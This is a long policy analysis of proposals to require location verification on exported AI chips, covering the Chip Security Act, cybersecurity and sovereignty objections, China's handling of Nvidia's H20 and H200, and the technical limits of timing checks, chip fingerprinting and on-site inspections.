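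Some opponents also expect location verification to slow the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, warned of extra components, higher power consumption and processing overhead that could slow the development of AI models, but it gave no measurements. The warning is plausible for a redesigned chip, but much less so for software that occasionally requests a signature from a chip. Nvidia's monitoring agent uses under 1% of a processor's time.

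Opponents have a better argument about liability. The U.S. Congress text of the May 2025 Senate bill would have required anyone who "has received" an export licence to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place. The wording doesn't limit this duty to chips sold after the law takes effect, so an exporter could arguably have to report on older chips that carry no location check and have passed through several owners. For example, a company might legally export 1,000 chips to a distributor, which resells them, and two years later somebody might offer one for sale in Shenzhen.

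The exporter would not be guilty of smuggling just because a later owner smuggled the chip, but it could break the law by failing to report "credible information", which the bill does not define. An anonymous tip or a photograph of a serial number on a resale site might count. A cautious legal department would probably report everything, and BIS would have to sort through the reports.

Huizenga's June 2026 text would let Commerce demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip, and would treat any violation as a breach of the main export control law. It also required Commerce to seek public comments on who should have to report and how. Those comments might have settled many of the uncertainties, but only after Congress had created the duty.

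### The objection to government control

ITI accepts voluntary location checks. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told the Senate Banking Committee that companies sometimes have "valid commercial reasons" to verify locations. He objected that a government mandate would make Washington appear to be extending its control over American technology abroad. He considered allies' fears about that technology unfounded but commercially important, and noted that worries about an American kill switch had prompted a European Union proposal to assess the bloc's dependence on foreign cloud services.

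TechNet made a related argument about data sovereignty, the principle that a country's own laws should govern data and computers on its territory. Foreign governments might think a compulsory check gives the United States a permanent view into systems inside their borders, even if it collected no user data. They could respond by restricting American hardware or requiring local alternatives. Huizenga's June text addressed this by requiring Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with strict data laws. The associations offered more predictions than evidence about how many sales might be lost because of this perception.

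ITI's concession weakens the security case against location checks. If a check were dangerous in itself, customers would be unwise to accept it from Nvidia even voluntarily. But under a mandate, customers could not refuse a badly designed check, and the same design may end up in many more machines.

The associations would prefer to give BIS more money. Flynn supported a $215 million increase in its budget, which he described as a 90% rise. More investigators would help expose shell companies and unauthorised users, which timing checks can't do. But the two measures are compatible, since investigators could use location results to decide where to go first.

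### The cybersecurity objection

Luke O'Grady made the fullest security argument against a mandate in an article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, while Congress was considering the original bill. He does not say in the article who funds the Center, but its website also carries filings by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group.

Opponents of a mandate note that chips exported to Malaysia are also sold in the United States and allied countries, so a flaw in the location mechanism could affect government, military and hospital systems as well as the exported chips. An attacker who found a flaw might first learn where sensitive machines were, then use the same mechanism to break in and disrupt them. Old chips would increase the risk, because they could keep a vulnerable mechanism for years after newer models had replaced it, and security teams already struggle to protect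 equipment that manufacturers no longer support.

How serious this is depends on what the mechanism does. People debating it often conflate four functions that carry very different risks and that the bill treated differently.

| Function | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a location | Required for exported chips | One accepted method; audits and company attestations could replace it |
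| Recording locations centrally | Commerce may do it | Commerce may do it |
| Running extra firmware | One way to comply | One way to comply |
| Disabling a chip remotely | Commerce must study changes to how smuggled chips work, and require any it finds appropriate | Commerce has no duty to require it |

### Reporting and recording a location

A leaked timing result would usually be of little use to an attacker, because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km) and the addresses of many large data centres are already public. The result would matter more if the installation were secret or if an attacker could link it to a customer's name. Huizenga's June text excluded chips inside the United States, which addresses part of O'Grady's concern. Manufacturers might still ship the same software everywhere, in which case American owners would want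 to be able to turn it off.

The Action Fund replied that companies already collect data more revealing than a chip's rough location, such as power readings that can show when a customer is training a model. Fleet Intelligence does collect such data, so the added risk of sharing a rough location seems small. The argument is less persuasive as a defence of a mandate, because until recently customers could choose whether to share those readings.

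A central record of the location and user of every advanced American chip abroad would be much more sensitive than any single location reading, because it would interest foreign intelligence services, thieves and, in a war, military planners. O'Grady's article does not discuss such a record, though it is arguably the bill's clearest security risk.

The Action Fund's assurances about location data go further than the bill does. It said that companies would keep the data unless there was a problem to report, and that the bill did not permit government surveillance. But both the 2025 Senate bill and the June 2026 text let Commerce keep a central record and require companies to supply the data for it. Commerce might never use that power, and it could collect the data once a year instead of continuously. However, the clause remained after a year of revisions, during which a sponsor who wanted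 to rule out a government database could have deleted it.

Nvidia's inventory already holds much of the same information for enrolled machines, so some of the risk exists even if Congress passes no mandate. A mandate would expand these records and could create a government copy that attackers could also target.

### Running extra firmware

Supporters' best answer to the cybersecurity objection is that advanced chips already contain the most sensitive part of a location check, a private key. ASF and GeoComply explain that the check can use this key, so the manufacturer doesn't need to add a new secret to the chip. Foster said in May 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. GeoComply would benefit from a mandate, but Reuters reported no such interest among the experts.

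Reusing attestation reduces the new risk but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to write software that passes messages between the chip and the landmark servers, protect the servers' credentials, and keep a connection open through the data centre's firewall. According to CSIS, critics fear that chips which "call home" give attackers another route in. Software vulnerabilities can also be serious, even if the Action Fund is right that a software update introduces "no new hardware vulnerabilities".

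The security risk would depend heavily on the design. A program that only accepts a random number and returns a signature gives an attacker very little to exploit, but an agent that can also install updates or change a server's settings would be far more dangerous if someone took it over. The original bill left the choice of design to Commerce and the companies.

The bill also did not call for an analysis of whether the first location checks might introduce new vulnerabilities. It would have required Commerce to study that risk only for later mechanisms, in a study due six months after the first checks became compulsory. Huizenga's 2026 text improved on this by putting an assessment before the rules and requiring Commerce to consult cybersecurity experts.

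Neither O'Grady nor the Action Fund cites an attack on a working location check, or a test in which specialists tried to break one. O'Grady argues from the general rule that more code means more flaws, and the Action Fund argues from the fact that attestation already works. The rule is sound, but it applies to all monitoring software in a data centre, including software that customers choose to install. Congress would learn more than it can from either argument if the code were published and outsiders were paid to attack it, as the CNAS researchers proposed in 2024.

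### Disabling a chip remotely

An attacker could also use a remote shutdown function, which is the danger Reber had described for Nvidia. O'Grady warned that this could put lives at risk in hospitals or critical infrastructure without proper backup systems.

Both sides have misdescribed how the bill treats kill switches. O'Grady wrote that manufacturers would "in effect" install one, but the original bill ordered a study that might have led to one. The Action Fund claimed that the revised bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the sentence it quotes as proof only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them.

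The sponsors had added that sentence by 15 July 2025, about two months after the bill's introduction. A U.S. Congress draft from that date includes it, along with a similar assurance about mechanisms that "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. By June 2026, "undermine" had become "meaningfully undermine", which seems to allow small reductions in security.

Foster's own plans are better evidence for opponents' fear. Before he co-led the House bill, he told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence. In November 2026 he said he intended to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. Such a licence could work much like a kill switch, and it would be easier to introduce if a system already identified each chip and contacted it regularly.

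This is a stronger reason to watch the next bill closely than to reject a location check, because Foster's plan would need another vote in Congress and a new function that makes the chip refuse to run. The June 2026 text does not require remote disabling, but it could have made the distinction firmer by prohibiting Commerce from requiring it.

### The Clipper chip

Opponents often compare the bill to the Clipper chip, the National Security Agency's 1993 encryption device, which had a back door for law enforcement. According to O'Grady, an AT&T researcher revealed a major design flaw in the chip in 1994, political support collapsed, and only one commercial phone used it. CSIS adds that European and Asian companies sold alternatives by promising privacy and independence from the US government.

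The commercial part of the comparison is reasonable. In both cases the government wanted a feature that served its own purposes more than the buyer's, and asked customers to trust assurances about how officials would use it. Foreign buyers may distrust such a feature regardless of what it actually does, and a competitor can advertise a product without it.

The technical comparison with Clipper is much weaker. Clipper was designed to let officials read private communications, but signing a random number does not let anyone decrypt a customer's data. The Action Fund points out that Clipper needed special hardware and secret algorithms, whereas a location check could be a software update whose workings are public. However, the bill does not require companies to publish their code, so whether the workings are public would depend on the companies or on Commerce.

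The comparison would fit workload verification better, because checking what a chip is computing reveals something about the customer's work. In *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, republished by DQIndia, Flynn objected that the version before the House committee in March 2026 still raised the possibility of requiring workload verification. Huizenga's June text no longer named it among the methods to study, but kept a clause covering "any other method" the Secretary considered appropriate.

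## China's objection and the effect on chip sales

The Chinese government objected to location checks before American trade groups warned that the checks would make foreign buyers distrust American chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China.

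Nvidia launched the H20 in 2023, after Washington banned stronger chips. The US government stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and permitted it again in July, shortly before the summons, according to Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. In the week of the summons, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

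### What the regulator alleged

The regulator drew on the American debate in its short public statement. It noted that US lawmakers had called for location tracking on exported advanced chips, which Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took as a reference to the Chip Security Act. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed "mature" technologies for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) pointed out that the White House had published its AI Action Plan only the week before.

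The regulator cited laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information when it told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit proof, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator's statement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, identifies no expert and describes no test, specific flaw or other technical evidence. Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors.

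The claim about tracking had some support, because Representative Bill Foster and independent experts had said in May that Nvidia's chips were capable of a location check, though not that anyone was running one. The claim about remote shutdown had much less support. Foster wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting, but that is not evidence that an H20 contained a kill switch. The Chip Security Act might not have covered the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the main performance limits.

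A Chinese buyer could reasonably object even without proof of a backdoor. Congress was considering a bill to help keep American chips out of China, and the bill's sponsors wanted officials to study much stronger mechanisms later. A Chinese bank or ministry that installed American chips would depend on firmware it could not fully inspect, from a company that has to obey American law. Even if the first location check only signed a random number, the buyer would have to trust the US government never to ask for more. American officials used similar reasoning when they restricted Huawei's telecoms equipment, because they worried about what the Chinese government could order the company to do in future.

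The buyer could avoid a location check by disconnecting the server from outside networks, but that would not work with a chip that needed periodic permission to run, the kind of control Foster had in mind.

### From the H20 to the H200

On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks, discouraging them from using H20s. The advice was strongest for government and national security work by state enterprises or private companies. That emphasis fits a real security worry, since a government that only wanted to help domestic chipmakers would have had more reason to press the big internet companies, which buy the most chips. But *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* linked the chips' "cool welcome" to a broader concern about American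 control over China's supply of high-end GPUs.

In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS began to review applications case by case in January. The payment was a tariff charged when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, entered the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Routing the chips through the United States is unlikely to have reassured Chinese security officials, since Reuters had reported in August 2025 that American authorities were hiding trackers in some chip shipments.

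US approval led to few deliveries at first. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers were getting licences but deliveries were still negligible.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* specified that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them. China thus had its own rule about where American chips could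 go, but enforced it through import approvals rather than signals from the chips.

Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China at that point, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). But it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

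Many of the chips had not reached the mainland. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The stockpile figure is hard to square with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sales that quarter, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

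In early December, American policy still allowed licensed H200 sales to China, but Nvidia was not selling the chips there and Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, continued to defend selling chips to China, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

### How much location verification explains

The United States restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025, before the Chip Security Act was introduced, so location verification cannot explain that interruption. No US rule required a location check on the H20s and H200s that Nvidia could sell to China afterwards. The proposals could have reduced sales only by making Chinese officials and buyers worry about what the chips already contained or what Congress might require later.

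That worry probably contributed to the advice against H20s in the summer of 2025, since the regulator explicitly mentioned the American proposals at around the time the notices went out. The worry is less evident in China's treatment of the H200. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reported that Chinese officials told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited quantities for training AI models. The officials wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). A chip that could reveal its location could do so during either task. The distinction makes more sense as industrial policy, because domestic chips had yet to match the H200, which was particularly useful for training.

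Chinese companies also kept trying to buy Nvidia hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These are only orders, and Beijing could still block the imports, but the companies would not have placed them if they thought Nvidia's chips were too dangerous to use.

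Prices in the unofficial market also suggest that some buyers wanted the chips badly enough to accept whatever risk of tracking they saw. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. These high prices mostly reflect scarcity, however.

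The evidence suggests two possible reasons for Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s, neither involving location checks. Beijing was holding up imports, and Nvidia faced growing pressure at home. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were causing major changes in the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) connected closer scrutiny of the company's China sales to revelations that Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Huang told the Senate that he never gave her sensitive information. Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds almost two weeks after the halt.

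These causes cannot be completely separated. Reuters attributed Beijing's limits on the H200 to concern about dependence on American technology. Depending on a chip that Washington might one day disable is particularly bad, but so is depending on one that Washington bans in April and permits in July. Even if Congress had never discussed location verification, Chinese officials would have had good reasons to favour domestic suppliers.

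Sales to China are also a poor measure of what a mandate would cost. The strongest American chips cannot legally be exported there, and the weaker ones licensed for export don't need a location check. A mandate would mainly put at risk sales in other countries, where buyers are allowed to have the chips but might resent having to prove that they haven't moved.

### Buyers outside China

The Chip Security Act's sponsors expect location checks to increase sales in those countries. This can happen only if buyers accept the checks and BIS makes exports easier in return.

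Accepting location checks in return for faster licensing could be most useful in the Gulf. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A Gulf company planning a large data centre already has to satisfy American officials, so a location check might seem a small extra demand if it shortened the wait. It would offer less to a company whose government had already negotiated access with the White House.

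The rule's new licence requirements also gave buyers in Southeast Asia more reason to accept checks. Richard Rudometkin, the supplier with a hub in Malaysia, was ready to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped with approvals, but his customers may be less willing. Some of the benefit would come from recovering sales that the November rule had put at risk. A Malaysian company that gets its licence quickly because of a location check avoids months of waiting, but it is no better off than it was in October, when it didn't need the licence.

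The rule's exemption for American-owned buyers partly supports the sponsors' case. BIS gave those buyers easier access in exchange for reports from exporters, though the reports do not have to include a location check.

European buyers would probably gain less. Many are in allied countries that few American officials regard as likely routes to China, so faster licences would help them little, and they worry more about American control over their data. The German advice on Fleet Intelligence and the European Union's proposal to assess its dependence on foreign cloud services both reflect that worry. But this distrust may not reduce sales. Europe has planned €30 billion of AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, most of which Stan describes as unfunded. If they are built, they will need advanced chips, and most of the best ones are American. Their operators might well buy from Nvidia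 and use the contract to limit what data it receives.

Foreign governments protested against the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, and opponents of a mandate could reasonably cite this as a warning. However, that system would have limited how many chips many countries could buy. A rule that required location verification without limiting anyone's purchases might get a much milder reaction.

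Nvidia's behaviour is perhaps the best evidence against a large loss of sales. The company knows its customers better than the trade associations do, and it required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence before Congress made it do anything. Huang told senators in December that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*), and he also presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. He would have had little reason to promote the tool if he expected it to drive many customers to competitors. But he was under heavy political pressure, and Nvidia may have accepted some lost sales to avoid a stricter law.

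Any loss might also be slow to appear in revenue. Chip production has struggled to keep up with demand, according to ABC News, so a company that loses one buyer can often sell the same chips to another. Its revenue could hold steady for several quarters while some customers began to design their next data centres around a competitor's products, which is the kind of damage the trade groups fear.

### What would settle the dispute

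The two claims can both be true, because a location check could win sales in Malaysia and lose them in Germany. Total sales are therefore a poor test, especially when US limits keep changing. More specific comparisons would tell us more:

- **Orders from neoclouds and exempt buyers.** Once Nvidia's requirement starts, neoclouds in a country such as Malaysia will have to use Fleet Intelligence, but banks and universities there will not. If only the neoclouds cut their orders, and they buy more from AMD or Huawei, the check is probably costing Nvidia sales.
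- **Licence decisions.** If the sponsors are right, BIS should approve more applications, or approve them faster, when the buyer agrees to a location check. BIS would have to choose at random which applicants to ask, since honest buyers are more likely to volunteer and would probably do better anyway.
- **Tenders and contracts.** A buyer that rejects American chips because of location checks may say so in its purchasing terms. One that accepts the chips but restricts the data they send has a privacy concern that Nvidia can address without losing the sale.
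- **China's response to inspection.** If Beijing relaxed its import limits after Nvidia let Chinese engineers examine the H200's firmware, that would suggest security was the main obstacle. If it kept the limits until domestic chips caught up, industrial policy would be the better explanation.

Some evidence could come from public comments on the November rule, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027. Companies in the five affected countries could say whether they would accept location checks in return for faster licences.

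## Can software show where a chip is if its owner wants to hide it?

Software can show that a chip is near a particular place if the chip responds quickly with a valid signature, but it cannot locate a chip whose owner never lets it respond. An owner who has moved chips to a forbidden country has a strong incentive to defeat the check, and most of the evidence so far comes from owners who cooperated.

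The first public arguments overlooked the difference between an owner who cooperates and one who wants to hide a chip. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 5 May 2025) quoted Representative John Moolenaar as saying that the technology for location tracking "already exists". The article's best example was Google, which already tracked its own AI chips and others in its data centres for security reasons, according to two people with direct knowledge. But Google owns those data centres and had no reason to hide the chips from itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association therefore had a point about chips held by someone else when it called the mechanisms "untested" ten months later.

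### What the tests measured

The best published accuracy figures come from research on ordinary internet machines. Kohls and Diaz tested one method in Europe in 2022, and Sheng and colleagues tested another in the United States in 2024. IAPS's implementation memo cites this research to support its design. The small June 2026 test on a rented GPU is closer to the real task.

| Test | What it located | Landmarks | Result | Owner's role |
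|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz, 2022 | Machines in Europe | 80, drawn from a network of 3,500 | Median error under 100 km | Machines took part |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2024 | Machines in the United States | 450 | Similar to the European test | Machines took part |
| Rented GPU, 2026 | One GPU | 169 that responded | Ruled out 9 of 11 false locations | The renter ran the test |

The median error was just under 100 km, so half the estimates were further off than that. Errors of this size hardly matter for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, more than 2,000 km from mainland China, but they matter a good deal in Taiwan, which is only about 130 km from the mainland at the closest point. The memo therefore recommends particularly dense coverage there and near the border between the two Koreas.

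Europe and the United States are also easy places to run such a test because they have many well-connected networks. In countries with less developed infrastructure, internet providers may send domestic traffic abroad and back, so a landmark could receive a slow reply even from a chip in the same city. The memo cites no comparable test in Southeast Asia, where US officials are most worried about diversion, and says accuracy in the permitted countries still "requires empirical validation".

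The research figures also depend on calibration. In the method the memo recommends, landmarks first ping each other to measure how delay relates to distance on real networks. A curve that about 95% of those measurements fall below is then used to convert a chip's delay into a maximum distance. The resulting circle is much smaller than the one based on the speed of light, but it can exclude the chip's true position because some measurements lie beyond the curve. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a related approach that uses past data to find the most likely location. Both approaches assume that a chip's connection behaves like those in the data, which is reasonable for an honest owner but risky for a smuggler. A test based on the speed of light doesn't need this assumption, but more honest chips fail it.

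The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that working prototypes also exist on Nvidia's H100 AI chip, and Avellar and Grunewald describe one as "rudimentary". Neither source reports the number of landmarks used or the error in kilometres. The prototypes are good evidence that an H100 can take part in a timing check, but they don't establish how often the check would be right across thousands of chips.

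Estimates of the remaining work vary. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers he didn't think the update would be "that much work" for Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald include timing checks among the methods that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of timing checks as high, but gives a timescale of two to four years and calls their precision relatively low. Its estimate may be longer because a check on an agreement between governments has to withstand a government that wants to cheat.

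None of these results comes from a data centre whose owner was really trying to hide AI chips. A useful trial would give some chips to a well-funded team, let the team put them wherever it liked, and count how many the system wrongly reported as being in a permitted country. BIS could run one for far less than the cost of a national mandate.

### What Nvidia told Foster

According to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia's private reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", which suggests that the company was more confident than its trade association. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that the magazine observed that this remark went further than anything Nvidia had said in public. Nvidia did not put the remark in writing or confirm it.

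Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account needs some caution. But he has designed chips and is less likely than most members of Congress to have misunderstood an engineer. It is less clear what "this" meant. According to Newsroom America, the bill as drafted accepts facility inspections and company attestations as well as pings. An Nvidia representative could sincerely say that the company was able to meet those requirements without believing that software could expose a determined smuggler.

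Nvidia has also left this question open in its public statements. According to AI Frontiers, the company acknowledged in 2025 that a system to transmit "limited telemetry", including location, would be technically feasible. But telemetry can be just what a server reports about itself, which is weak evidence if whoever controls the server wants to mislead. When MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company did not answer directly. It sent a statement that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion" of controlled products. By the end of November, Nvidia was requiring foreign neoclouds to use the same software to help combat smuggling.

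Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily. The reason matters because a company might withhold a working feature that it expects customers to dislike.

### Slow replies and secret keys

Extra delay can only widen the area in which a chip might be. An owner who deliberately slowed the replies would gain little, because the area would become very large, perhaps covering the whole world, and AI Frontiers points out that regulators could treat this as a warning sign. But it would not prove that the owner was hiding the chip, since honest owners with poor connections also produce large areas.

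A chip that seems closer than it is would be a more serious problem. Avellar and Grunewald accept that a malicious owner could cause this, and that anyone who controlled a landmark server could falsify its measurements. In its memo, IAPS expects such attempts to need considerable money and expertise, and to risk detection when investigators compare the readings with other network records. The method it recommends also tolerates a few landmarks that report false measurements. A trial against real opponents might show that these attacks are easier or harder than the experts expect.

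Nvidia would lose sales revenue if it found that a large customer had diverted chips, so CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark servers.

Even a perfect timing measurement would fail if someone copied the chip's secret key to another machine, which could then answer while the real chip was elsewhere. Petrie told AI Frontiers that the key is on the chip itself, very small and difficult to remove. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that someone with physical access to the chip might still extract the key with laboratory tools such as ion beams and laser microscopes. Both could be right, because each chip has its own key and a smuggler with thousands of chips would have to repeat this slow, specialised work for each one, unless he found a flaw that exposed many keys at once.

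Tee and Happel propose to identify a GPU by small differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. In their method, the parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies slightly between chips. The server sends a new random number that changes the race each time, so an owner cannot reuse an old answer. They rented 24 H200s and ran the program 480 times. It matched a new result to the correct GPU 98.8% of the time when given one result, and every time when it used the better of two.

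Tee and Happel made a promising start on identifying chips, but they did not measure distance. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of just 1% in the running time, or 29 milliseconds, would make the distance estimate uncertain by about 2,900 km. They say the method would also need larger tests, evidence that fingerprints stay the same after transport and at different temperatures, and attempts by experts to break it. The manufacturer would have to record each chip's fingerprints before selling it, so the method would be of little use for chips already abroad.

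### When a chip does not answer

A chip that never connects to a landmark gives no location reading, so the server cannot distinguish a chip waiting for repair in a warehouse from one running in Shenzhen.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that location checks would let BIS sort exported chips into those "very likely to not have been smuggled" and those that "warrant further investigation". Chips that don't respond to the checks would go into the second group, so the sorting would be less useful if many chips that haven't been smuggled also fail to respond at any given time.

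Suppose a company has exported 100,000 chips and smugglers have taken 1,000 of them, none of which responds to location checks. If 5% of the other 99,000 are offline on a given day, 4,950 legitimate chips are also unresponsive, and about one unresponsive chip in six is smuggled. If only 0.5% of legitimate chips stay offline for a whole month, 495 of them remain unresponsive alongside the 1,000 smuggled ones, and about two unresponsive chips in three are smuggled. These percentages are invented, but they show how waiting can turn an almost useless signal into a good lead, though it also gives the smugglers a month's head start. Nvidia could probably estimate the real percentages from Fleet Intelligence, which already records when machines go offline.

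Accidental failures also tend to come in groups, because one broken connection can stop every chip in a data centre from responding. An investigator might account for thousands of chips with a phone call and a test after the connection returned. Smuggled chips may disappear in groups too, so the fact that many chips stopped responding together doesn't show that the cause was accidental.

A rule that requires location checks therefore has to say several things about silence:

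- how often a chip must answer, and how long it may stay silent before someone has to explain;
- who must explain, particularly after the chip has changed hands;
- what counts as an explanation, such as a valid reply once the chip is back online, or an inspection;
- what happens if no explanation comes.

The House committee's March 2026 text partly covers the first point by requiring a report after a "reasonable time", which Commerce would define. On the second, CSET recommends making one body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and checking it, however often the chip is resold. This is better than relying on each owner to pass on the duty, because smugglers are the least likely to do so. IAPS's memo also proposes requiring owners to report when they resell or retire a chip, so that officials do not spend time looking for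 scrapped chips.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to test an explanation without using the network. BIS would choose chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner in Malaysia whose chips were really in China would have little time to bring a selected chip back. Data centres already replace some hardware, and a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year.

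Avellar and Grunewald rate the likely effectiveness of these requests as high, though embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. CSET judges "mail-in inspections" less robust than a ping-based system. But the requests would help most with isolated or stored chips, which pings cannot reach.

### Four ways to run the check

Location verification software could use the same timing method whether a customer chooses to install it, a seller requires it by contract or the law requires it. All three arrangements would give the same answer if the owner cooperated, but officials could draw different conclusions from a refusal in each case. An inspection produces a different kind of evidence from the software.

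| Design | If the owner cooperates | If the owner does not | Who escapes most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in software | A valid, fast reply shows the chip is near a landmark | Little, because honest owners may also decline | Anyone who does not install it |
| Software required by contract | The same | The customer has broken its terms, and the seller can stop supplying it | Buyers with no contract with the seller |
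| Required check with a duty to respond | The same | The chip is unaccounted for, and someone must report it | Owners beyond the reach of US law |
| On-site inspection | Working chips were there that day | Refused entry or missing chips justify an investigation | Owners whom inspectors seldom visit |

Opt-in software helps honest companies prove where their chips are. It could become more informative if almost all of them used it, because refusing would then be unusual. Until then, too many customers lack the software for an investigator to treat them all as suspects.

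A contract discourages a customer from refusing location verification only if the customer still wants something from the seller. A shell company that has received its only order wants nothing more. The customer must also believe that the seller will penalize refusal, and Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said what will happen to operators that decline Fleet Intelligence.

A legal duty to respond can cover buyers who never deal with the manufacturer, but if the shell company has closed and the chips are in China, nobody there is likely to answer a letter from BIS. The report would have to come from the exporter or whichever body is responsible for the chip. BIS would learn from it which chips are missing and where officials last knew them to be. That is enough to start an investigation and to look harder at the same reseller's next application, but not to prove that the chips are in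 China.

On-site inspection is the only one of the four methods that can check a chip without a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly effective but invasive, and better suited to risky exports than routine use. Inspectors need an accurate list of what should be in the building, but BIS's current records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are there now.

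The replica servers in the Super Micro case also show that checking labels is not enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs and asking a powered-on chip for cryptographic proof of its identity. Video inspections would be cheaper, but they rate these as less effective, partly because AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data centre.

Inspections can also miss chips at sites that inspectors don't visit, and better equipment would not fix this. In the 1980s, nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on facilities, which contributed to their failure to detect a secret weapons programme. Similarly, an inspector who visits only the data centre named on a licence may confirm that its chips are present but learn nothing about another building. CSET, like Avellar and Grunewald, would therefore combine a central ping-based system with inspections to follow up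 its leads.

### What Fleet Intelligence can prove

Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that Nvidia is combining software that it requires foreign cloud providers to use with physical checks at customers' sites. The article's page title calls the software, Fleet Intelligence, "hardware-level location tracking", but it is a program that customers install on their servers.

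How much the program can prove depends partly on the chip's age. Converge Digest reported that the program offered no attestation for Hopper chips, such as the H100, at its May 2026 release. Voltgrid News relayed the same limit at the end of November, when Nvidia announced the requirement for neoclouds. An official reading a Hopper chip's entry therefore has to trust the owner's server.

The gap is odd, because researchers built their prototypes on the H100. Nvidia may have decided that Hopper's protections were too weak to rely on. A neocloud with a data centre full of H100s could meet Nvidia's requirement, but Nvidia would have little protection against a false report.

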